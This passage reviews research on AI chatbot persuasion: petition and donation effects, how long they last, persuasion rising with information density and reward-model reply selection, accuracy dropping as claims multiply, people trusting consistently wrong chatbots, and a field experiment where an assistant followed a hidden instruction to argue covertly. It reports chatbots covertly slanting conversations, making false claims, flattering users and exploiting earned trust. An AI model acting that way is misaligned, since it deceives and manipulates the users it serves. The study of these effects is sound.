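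In the first experiment, in September 2025, conversations averaging about five exchanges raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points. People also gave the organisation 8 pence more from their earned bonus, and were 11.3 points more likely to keep a donation with it rather than switch it to another charity. The conversations had a small effect on a tedious task, clicking the screen to raise money, but this depended heavily on the child-poverty petition. In the second experiment, in March 2026, conversations raised signing by an average of 19.7 points. The researchers tried eight strategies, which raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. The most successful strategy let the model choose how to combine all the others.

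The researchers then tested whether the conversations that changed minds most also produced the most signatures. They compared the average effect on support for the petition with the average effect on signing it, for each of the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and each of the eight strategies in the second. The correlation was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

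Opinion and action may still be related despite these low correlations. With only eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also won similar numbers of signatures, which makes any correlation harder to detect. And because the figures compare strategies rather than individuals, the people who changed their minds may still have been the ones who signed.

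Comparing the eight strategies gives more evidence that changing opinions is separate from getting people to act. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, yet it won the fewest signatures. Getting people to plan when and how they would act, or to make a series of growing commitments, won more. How much people said they had learned closely tracked the change in opinion in both experiments, but it did not track signing.

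The likely explanation is that the two changes occurred mostly in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from existing supporters. Someone who already thinks pig farming is cruel has little room to agree more strongly, but may never have got round to signing anything. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the American election. The chatbots changed candidate preferences mainly among opponents of the candidate they promoted, and raised the stated likelihood of voting mainly among that candidate's supporters.

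Opinion studies may therefore mislead about behaviour. A regulator that tests two chatbots might concentrate on the one that changes opinions twice as much, even if the other is better at getting sympathisers to donate, which the test didn't measure. Opinion studies can also overstate effects on behaviour. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people to draft a social media post about their conspiracy theory. The chatbots that had argued for the theory raised belief considerably but had much less effect on people's willingness to post in its favour, perhaps because people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they half believe.

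This is a reason not to rank chatbots or techniques by opinion change, but chatbots can still affect behaviour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chatbot raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a control conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years added less than 7 pence. However, an unexpected £1 is easy to give away, and a signature takes a minute. None of these experiments shows that a conversation can get someone to hand over their savings or refuse a vaccine.

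### What remains after weeks and months

| Experiment | Outcome | Delay | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements | 2 weeks | The shift, though regression to the mean may explain part of it |
| Lin and colleagues | Candidate preference, United States | About a month | About a third of the effect |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | The reduction was still present |
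| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Policy opinions | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Charitable giving | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

The longest follow-up shows most clearly how the effects fade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated the policies once more. About a seventh of the chatbots' effect remained, while the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. The researchers had preregistered their main analyses but not this one, though a decline this large leaves little doubt that the effects generally fade.

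Reductions in conspiracy beliefs may last longer than changes in political opinions because few people hear new arguments for their particular theory every week, whereas news and friends keep influencing their politics. No experiment has compared the two directly, so this is a guess.

How much the fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. A campaign that talks to voters the night before an election only needs the effect to last until the polls close. Petition signatures and donations still count after the effect has faded. Fading protects people most against influence that works slowly, by changing what they believe over the years. It protects them less if the chatbot can repeat the conversation, and a companion talks to its user every day. None of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect, add to it or start to annoy people.

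### A captive audience

Researchers paid participants in the petition experiments about £12 an hour, required them to have a conversation and excluded those who failed an attention check. Fewer than one in twenty dropped out after being assigned a conversation. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions gave the chatbot a somewhat captive audience, and suggest that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle outside a survey. A referee of Lin and colleagues' paper raised a similar concern, adding that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments.

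Random assignment can establish that the conversation changed the participants' opinions, but not that anyone would choose to have the conversation. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone who talks to it by 13 points, but only one person in fifty talks to it. Average opinion in the population then moves by about a quarter of a point, no more than an ordinary advertising campaign might achieve.

Another, weaker objection is that paid participants might give the answers they think the researchers want. They seem to have little reason to keep doing so ten months later, and those who only wanted to please the researchers could have stopped before giving a petition site their real names.

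It is harder to know whether volunteers would respond as strongly. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI were more resistant. Someone who uses a companion every evening may well be both trusting and experienced, so we can't tell from these results whether they would move more or less than the average participant.

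The captive-audience objection applies most strongly to a political chatbot that has to persuade strangers to start talking. Mara's operator does not have that problem, because her users choose to open the app, and many pay for it. But they come for company, and might close the app if Mara began to lecture them about rent control. The persuader in all of these experiments was a stranger, so the results don't show how much more or less people would be swayed by a character they had known for a year.

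## Why chatbots persuade: facts, training and errors

How far a chatbot shifts someone's opinion might depend on its size, its training, its instructions or what it knows about that person. Most experiments vary only one or two of these. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied all four in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They ran three experiments in Britain with 19 models and 707 political positions, and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. Participants rated a position before and after a chatbot argued for it. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

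### Size, training and instructions

The average conversation moved opinion by about 9 points. The table shows how much difference each change made.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 with GPT-4o, 3.6 with GPT-4.5 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training by the developer (GPT-4o of March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 |
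| Fine-tuning open-weight models on successful conversations | 0.3, which could be chance |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model | 2.3 with open-weight models, 0.6 with closed ones |
| Telling the model to supply facts, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

The 200-word message alone moved opinion by 6 to 7 points, so about two-thirds of the effect did not require conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the initial shift.

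To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave the same basic chat training to open-weight models with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters. The larger models were more persuasive, but size did not reliably predict persuasiveness among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both are thought to be much larger. The trend across all models implies that a hundredfold increase in training computation would add only 3.2 points, slightly less than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI's training methods are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what caused that gap.

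The researchers also tried eight sets of instructions. The plainest, which told the models only to be as persuasive as they could, moved opinion by 8.3 points. Telling them to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Two techniques did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing. Human canvassers have changed people's minds lastingly with deep canvassing, so the models may have been bad at it.

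### Picking the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried two ways of training chatbots to persuade. In one, they fine-tuned open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, but found no detectable gain in persuasiveness.

The other way left the chatbot's own weights unchanged and added a reward model, which scores replies instead of writing them. The researchers trained the reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations for which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved, so it learned to predict from the conversation so far how far an opinion would move. Suppose the chatbot arguing against the rent law uses this reward model, and a user writes that her landlord is greedy. The chatbot drafts at least twelve replies, the reward model estimates how persuasive each would be, and the software sends her the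 one with the highest score. The process repeats at every turn, and she never sees the other drafts.

The preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that this raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then a frontier model. The comparison somewhat overstates what the small model can do alone, because the reward model that chose between its replies was a much larger model, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Small operators without a similar reward model might not get the same result.

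Closed models gained much less from the reward model. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts are more alike, which leaves less to choose from.

### Information density

Most changes that made chatbots more persuasive also raised their information density, the number of checkable factual claims they made per conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims in 91,000 conversations, and its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. When told to supply facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of opinion change.

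Overall, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the experiments' conditions, which were particular combinations of model, training and instructions. Among models that their developers had post-trained, it accounted for 75%. These figures help explain why some chatbots persuaded more than others, but not why only some people changed their minds.

They also don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to supply facts may also change a chatbot's tone and the length of its replies. With open-weight models, the reward model added 2.3 points of persuasion but only about 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of those points. Either each claim persuades much more when a chatbot makes few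 of them, or the reward model also picked replies that were better in ways the number of claims doesn't measure.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested the idea more directly by slowing the chatbot down. The elite debaters in their experiments typically took a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the chatbot produced nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 and its effect fell by 4.2 points. It then did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising with the AI that had beaten them. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and of the arguments' strength each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well the chatbot understood them fell by only about 7.

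Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in average effect. The researchers plotted claims on a scale where each doubling counts equally, so an extra claim makes more difference for a persuader who makes few claims than for one who makes many. This may partly explain the puzzle about the reward model.

It is less clear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims on it. That would be closer to manipulation, because it would exploit a mental shortcut. The data cannot separate these explanations.

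Chatbots seem to be making more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the persuasion instructions from the *Science* study with a newer model and found 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the original study. The newer model is the most likely reason, but the comparison was not controlled. More facts do not necessarily lead to more action, because the instruction to supply facts produced the fewest signatures in the petition experiments.

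### More claims, less accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims made by the chatbots in the *Science* study. It rated 81% as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of human fact-checkers. But the more persuasive conditions tended to be less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the instruction to supply facts cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In open-weight models, the reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Imitation training raised their accuracy by almost 5 points, though it had not made them more persuasive.

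Newer and larger models were not reliably more accurate. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 got more than 30% of its claims wrong, about the same share as the 8-billion-parameter Llama. GPT-3.5, released more than two years earlier, was about 13 percentage points more accurate. Perhaps a model that has to produce many factual claims runs out of well-supported ones and starts to produce false ones, but the study did not test this.

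To estimate what a determined persuader could achieve, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose combination of features should have been the most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. They averaged 22.5 claims each, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average conversation.

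This pattern seems to arise because making more claims produces more falsehoods, not because falsehoods persuade better than truths. Telling the 405-billion-parameter Llama to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all the conditions provides stronger evidence. After the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive.

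False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had similar associations with opinion change, and that people rarely noticed the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

How much this matters depends on the subject. A chatbot arguing honestly for either side of a rent law can fill its replies with facts, but far fewer facts support a conspiracy theory. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote such theories fell by about two-thirds. In cases like that, much of the persuasion comes from false claims, even if being false doesn't make them more convincing.

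### Taking the facts away

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested whether a chatbot needs facts to persuade. They had 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory take part in different versions of the debunking conversation from their earlier work. The standard version, with GPT-4, reduced belief by 10.9 points. In another version, they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. It used stories and analogies instead, and often asked people to think about the victims of the events. Belief fell by only 3.8 points. When they told the model to inform people and not to persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the standard version.

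This is good evidence that most of the effect depends on factual argument, though the version without facts also lacked logical rebuttals and cited almost no sources. It is not evidence that more facts make a chatbot more persuasive. A shorter version halved the length of the replies and cut the number of claims from about 26 to 18 per conversation, but belief still fell by 13.8 points. At the *Science* study's rate of 0.3 points per claim, the reduction in claims should have made the effect about 2.5 points smaller. The best estimate was that the effect was 2.7 points larger, and the range of plausible values extended only to 1.5 points smaller.

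That comparison is rough, because the two studies counted claims differently and measured different kinds of belief. For most comparisons between versions, the experiment was also too small to reliably detect a difference under 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the entire effect. Still, Costello and colleagues offer the sensible explanation that having the right counterevidence may matter more than having a lot of it. A man who believes that the moon landings were faked because the flag appeared to wave needs to hear about the rod along its top edge, and another twenty facts about the Apollo programme may add little. Someone with a loose opinion about rent control has no single objection that must be answered, so the number of facts could matter more.

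### Personal details and dialogue

Much of the public worry about AI persuasion concerns personal data. This worry became widespread after reports that the firm Cambridge Analytica had used such data to target voters in the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US presidential election. Research is divided on whether personal data makes chatbots more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts this result with large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong general prompt.

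Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored messages nor conversations were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on what schools should teach. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their characteristics and beliefs. The rest had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. Most of the effects were between 2.5 and 4 points.

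This agrees with the *Science* study on tailoring. Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of about 2 points, so they would have missed a gain of 0.4 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues could measure a gain that small because their sample was so large. They supplied personal information in the prompt, in fine-tuning and in the reward model, and no method added more than 1 point.

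The disagreement with Salvi and colleagues may come from what each study means by personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that results may conflict because some studies use people's initial preferences while others use demographic data. The accuracy of the personalisation also matters. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of two studies, but appeals written for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both.

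The figure of 0.4 points also reflects only the value of knowing about someone in advance, on top of what the conversation revealed. In the *Science* study, even a chatbot with no personal information could read everything the user typed and respond to it. A chatbot debunking a belief can likewise answer the evidence a user gives without having prior information about him. These results don't cover a companion with a year of notes about its user's marriage and money troubles. Argyle and colleagues allow that some hard-to-obtain piece of background might make a difference, or that personal details might work through a bond between the two sides.

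The results on dialogue conflict less than they seem to. Dialogue probably helps, but a single tailored message can have most of the same effect. In the *Science* study, conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a message. If a generic message moves opinion by 3 points, conversation would add another 1.5, which is at the limit of what Argyle and colleagues could detect. Their motivational interviews also gave people no new information or arguments and usually had the weakest effect, as one would expect if persuasion depends mostly on information. In a second experiment for *Just the Facts*, with 903 people, one tailored message from GPT-5.2 achieved an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%.

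### Trust in a chatbot that is often wrong

People who cannot spot a false claim might still learn to distrust a chatbot that makes many of them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments the adviser was a chatbot, which argued for the answer the researchers assigned it. For some participants the chatbot was right about the first four of these questions, and for others it was wrong about all four. On the fifth question the chatbot always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often it persuaded participants.

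| Experiment | Were participants told the right answers along the way? | Won after four right answers | Won after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participants unsure about the last question | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: participants unsure about the last question | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: participants confident and correct about the last question | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: participants confident and correct about the last question | No | 38% | 48% |

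People lost trust in a bad adviser only when someone told them the right answers. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce trust in the chatbot, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. In the second experiment, people rated the always-wrong chatbot as making more errors than the always-right one, but they followed both chatbots' advice equally often.

Knowing the subject gave some protection. Across the experiments, when people were 90% sure of their own view, a chatbot arguing for a true answer had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a false answer. The advantage almost disappeared when they were only 50% sure. But people mostly ask for advice about things they are unsure of.

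Flattery may also have helped. Chatbots that flattered the participant in their first message had about two and a half times the odds of winning, even after the researchers accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. *Just the Facts* found no link between rapport and belief change, though its rapport category covered common ground and patience more than praise.

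The third experiment is relevant to an old worry that an assistant could earn trust on matters people can check and exploit it on matters they can't. After the chatbot had given four answers that participants knew to be right, it talked 67% of them out of a correct answer they had been, on average, 95% sure of. This may be due more to people's readiness to trust chatbots than to the chatbot's good record. In a fourth experiment, with GPT-5 and adults recruited online, the chatbot won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, and the planned test showed no significant rise after four correct answers.

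The first three experiments used psychology students, and each of the four took place in a single session in which participants were not supposed to look anything up. In ordinary life people can search the web, ask a friend or wait to see how the advice turns out. But they may not learn whether it was right until years later, as with a pension, or ever, as with most political arguments. If Mara tells her user that the user's sister has always resented her, the user can't look up whether that is true.

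## From the experiment to daily use

The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that a person has to receive a political message before accepting or rejecting it. Experiments with paid participants mostly measure acceptance. They leave out exposure, which is whether and how often people encounter the content meant to influence them in everyday use. Some persuaders have to pay for exposure, while those who already have users have to wait for the right subject to come up.

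### The price of a conversation

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates what it would cost a political campaign to get people to talk to a chatbot. In the paper's first experiment, a chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for lower college fees for immigrants without legal status by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained a month later. A 5-point effect means one extra supporter for every 20 conversations. The researchers tried three ways of finding people to talk to the chatbot and compared the cost with that of a video advertisement.

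| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per extra supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paid participants from the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

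The YouTube advertisement looks expensive because the researchers assumed that only 1% of the effect measured in a survey would survive on YouTube, where people are waiting to watch something else. This was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign professionals they asked. With the median estimate, 14%, an extra supporter would cost about $7 instead of $100. The researchers made no similar reduction for the chatbot, although the people who came through Meta engaged with it less than the survey participants did. The chatbot's cost ($48 to $75 in the journal version, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*) is therefore an optimistic estimate and poor evidence that chatbots are cheaper than advertising.

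Few people accepted the invitation to chat, even for money. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 wrote the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers calculate that showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 extra supporters, or one for every 2,300 people who saw it. The YouTube advertisement would produce one for every 2,000, even on the most pessimistic assumption about its effect. Chen and colleagues later found newer chatbots more persuasive than advertisements. That should lower the cost per supporter, but it does not get more people to start a conversation.

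An invitation can get more responses when it concerns something the person has just done. For *Taming toxic talk* (2026), Foote, Kumar and colleagues contacted Reddit users whose comments moderators had removed as highly toxic, a category that includes insults and threats. About 12% responded, and 893 people took part. Depending on the version, the chatbot told stories, appealed to the community's norms or encouraged people to reflect on their behaviour. The researchers read 150 of the conversations closely. About a fifth of participants reflected on what they had done, some with remorse, and about a fifth of the conversations included some hostility.

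Over the next month, however, the participants' toxic behaviour did not differ significantly from that of a control group. Participants with a more hostile record had fewer good conversations, so those who talked most constructively may have been the least likely to offend again. The trial ran in 2023 and 2024 on older GPT models, and a habit of insulting strangers is probably harder to change than an opinion about college fees, so the result is weak evidence of what today's chatbots could achieve. Still, it is a reason not to treat a thoughtful transcript as evidence of changed behaviour.

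### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company whose assistant people already use doesn't have to buy their attention, but it has to fit its message into conversations about other things. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The claims reached users but were so out of place that the episode quickly became news.

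*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a subtler version would work. The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and invited nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to try it. Participants who already used AI could bring a file of preferences from their usual assistant. Everyone used the new assistant for four weeks, and their trust in it rose slightly. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

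For 1,422 of them, the researchers added a hidden instruction about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The model was to add one or two sentences opposing the user's existing view on basic income, but only if the conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". A second model checked the results and deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

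The other two groups used the same assistant without the instruction. In the final survey after eight weeks, one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it should have been an easy case. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it fits into conversations about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible interest in promoting it. The researchers paid participants $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, so the assistant had plenty of opportunities to bring up basic income.

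The assistant rarely brought up basic income. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested questions about money to its home page. All three groups received these changes, so they did not spoil the comparison. By the end, 60% of the covert group had been in at least one conversation where the assistant mentioned basic income, though it did so in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Without the additions, reaching 60% would have taken about 11 more weeks.

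| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude towards the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point, which could be chance | 21 percentage points |
| Rise in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade" | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
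| Rise in ratings of the chatbot as biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

The covert effect barely passed the planned statistical test, and its plausible values range from zero to 0.069 SD. Surveys in seven of the weeks found no effect and no sign that one was building up.

The tenfold gap somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old by then. They had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD would have lasted. If about 40% had remained after a month, as with GPT-4o in the *Science* study, the effect would have been about 0.14 SD, still four times the covert effect.

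### Rarity explains only part of the gap

The 0.034 SD figure is the effect of assignment, or the intent-to-treat effect. It averages over everyone whose assistant was given the hidden instruction, including people whose assistant never had a chance to follow it. A company deciding whether to add such an instruction would want this number. To find out whether the arguments themselves worked, we need the effect on the people who received them.

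The 60% figure is no use for this, because it counts any mention of basic income, including hedged ones that took no clear side. Velez and colleagues therefore counted conversations in which the assistant actually argued its assigned side. Among people who completed the final survey, the instruction raised the share who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. Suppose the other 49 in every hundred did not change at all. The average of 0.034 SD must then come entirely from the 51:

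0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

The researchers get 0.068 with unrounded figures. The calculation assumes the instruction affected people only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side. If the hedged mentions also influenced a few people, the true effect on those who heard the assistant argue its side is smaller.

Limited exposure accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. Even the people who were reached moved less than a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation, which leaves a factor of about five to explain.

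Much of the rest probably comes from how little the assistant said. In a typical covert conversation, its sentences naming basic income totaled 54 words, while the chatbot wrote 212 words in a typical open one. Someone asking about a tax form can also skip a remark about basic income without thinking about it, whereas people in the open conversation were asked to respond. Other experiments have found that most of a chatbot's persuasive effect comes from factual argument, and two sentences leave little room for that.

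Part of the reason may also be that the effect fades with time. Among people who had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD. With a seven-day window, it was 0.087 SD. People fell into these groups based on what they chose to talk about, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Velez and colleagues used participants' earlier chats to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to persuade them. The top third went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions did not visibly move further. This is weak evidence about the effect of repetition, because even the top third heard the argument less than twice on average in eight weeks.

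The models themselves could persuade people. In a separate test with 1,000 people, one conversation about basic income shifted attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the assistant's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, which users could choose instead.

In a more revealing pilot study on the same platform, researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. They secretly instructed the assistant to argue to some participants that social media is good for mental health, while the rest received a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. After nine weeks, the difference had almost disappeared. The researchers had not preregistered the pilot, but it suggests that covert persuasion can work reasonably well when the user is already discussing the subject. An operator with an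 agenda would probably achieve more by slanting the assistant's answers to questions about a subject than by slipping remarks about it into other conversations.

### What users noticed

Participants in the covert group were more likely than the control group to say the assistant felt biased and seemed to be trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 SD on each question. The hidden instruction thus changed people's opinion of the assistant more than their opinion of basic income.

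Velez and colleagues conclude that an operator faces a trade-off, because arguing harder would persuade more people but also alert more of them. The ratings of the open conversation support this, as does a simulation. The researchers took 437 messages that had led the assistant to mention basic income and generated new replies to them under the openly persuasive instruction. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the new replies 0.41 SD lower.

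The risk of losing users may still be a weak deterrent. A rise of 0.12 points on a five-point scale means that a few people felt somewhat more suspicious, not that anyone had worked out what the assistant was promoting. Neither trust in the assistant nor the number of messages people sent fell measurably, though the weekly payments gave participants a reason to stay. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. Ordinary users have had no such warning and might notice less. Grok's users noticed only because it kept bringing up South Africa in response to unrelated questions, such as ones about baseball.

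### How often people bring up politics

If slanted answers work best when users raise the subject themselves, it matters how often they do. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. In only 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, did users ask whom or what to vote for.

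*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's data from April and May, found that about half a percent of conversations were about politics, about the same share as home furnishing. This is much lower than 5.75% mainly because it counts only conversations whose main topic was politics. Only 3% of these conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

The figures from the field experiment are similar. About 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the midterms, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion, while 4.5% were about everyday money and work. The assistant had far more chances to bring up basic income than it would have had with most political subjects, but it still rarely did.

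But a small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of people. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If 0.51% of conversations concern elections and these are spread evenly among users, about a third of such people would have at least one conversation about elections in that time. The real share is probably lower, because people who follow politics closely are likely to account for many of these conversations. Those people also tend to be the hardest to persuade.

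Political use also rises sharply at election time. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding when it came to judicial races and ballot measures.

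A slanted answer might work well in these conditions. The voter has asked the question, has few settled views, and may read nothing else about the candidates for county judge before voting. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Californian who turned to Claude because he felt overwhelmed by a race with 61 candidates. It also reports that campaign strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots draw on more readily, such as bullet points, hoping for more favourable answers. If that works, the voter gets the campaign's message from the chatbot even though no one at the AI company planned it.

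No experiment has yet measured how much a slanted answer sways voters who ask for help with these contests. The closest evidence is the social media pilot, in which the researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it.

### How far the result reaches

The field experiment is the best evidence so far on covert political persuasion in ordinary use, but it tested only one issue and one cautious instruction. Some of its limits suggest that covert persuasion would usually be even weaker. Basic income was an easy subject for persuasion, participants had a financial reason to keep chatting, and the researchers changed the platform to create more opportunities to persuade. Velez and colleagues would expect a smaller effect on abortion or a presidential election.

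In other ways, the experiment may understate how much influence a determined developer could have. The researchers relied on a system prompt, but a developer could also use post-training, which made a large difference to persuasiveness in the *Science* study, or feed the assistant slanted search results. It could also favour one political side across hundreds of subjects, so most users would see some slanted content, though outside auditors would then have more to find.

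The participants had known the assistant for only four weeks when the covert arguments began. People who trusted it beforehand moved by 0.060 SD and the rest by 0.021. Chance could easily explain that difference, so it remains unclear whether years of reliable help would make an assistant's remarks more persuasive.

Small effects can also decide close elections. If half the voters in a referendum use the same assistant and it shifts their vote by one percentage point, the overall result shifts by half a point, enough to overturn a vote of 50.2% to 49.8%. But one point was the experiment's estimate for basic income, which was indistinguishable from zero. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to change election results significantly in the near future, and he worries more about a gradual loss of trust in institutions. The field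 experiment supports his view of elections with respect to covert persuasion by a general assistant, but it did not test for the loss of trust.

The result is harder to apply to a companion. Velez and colleagues studied an assistant whose political aim had little to do with what its users wanted, so openings to pursue that aim were rare. If Mara's operator wants her user to keep paying, any conversation is an opening, and an emotional bond might influence the user without any argument.

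## Attachment as a source of influence

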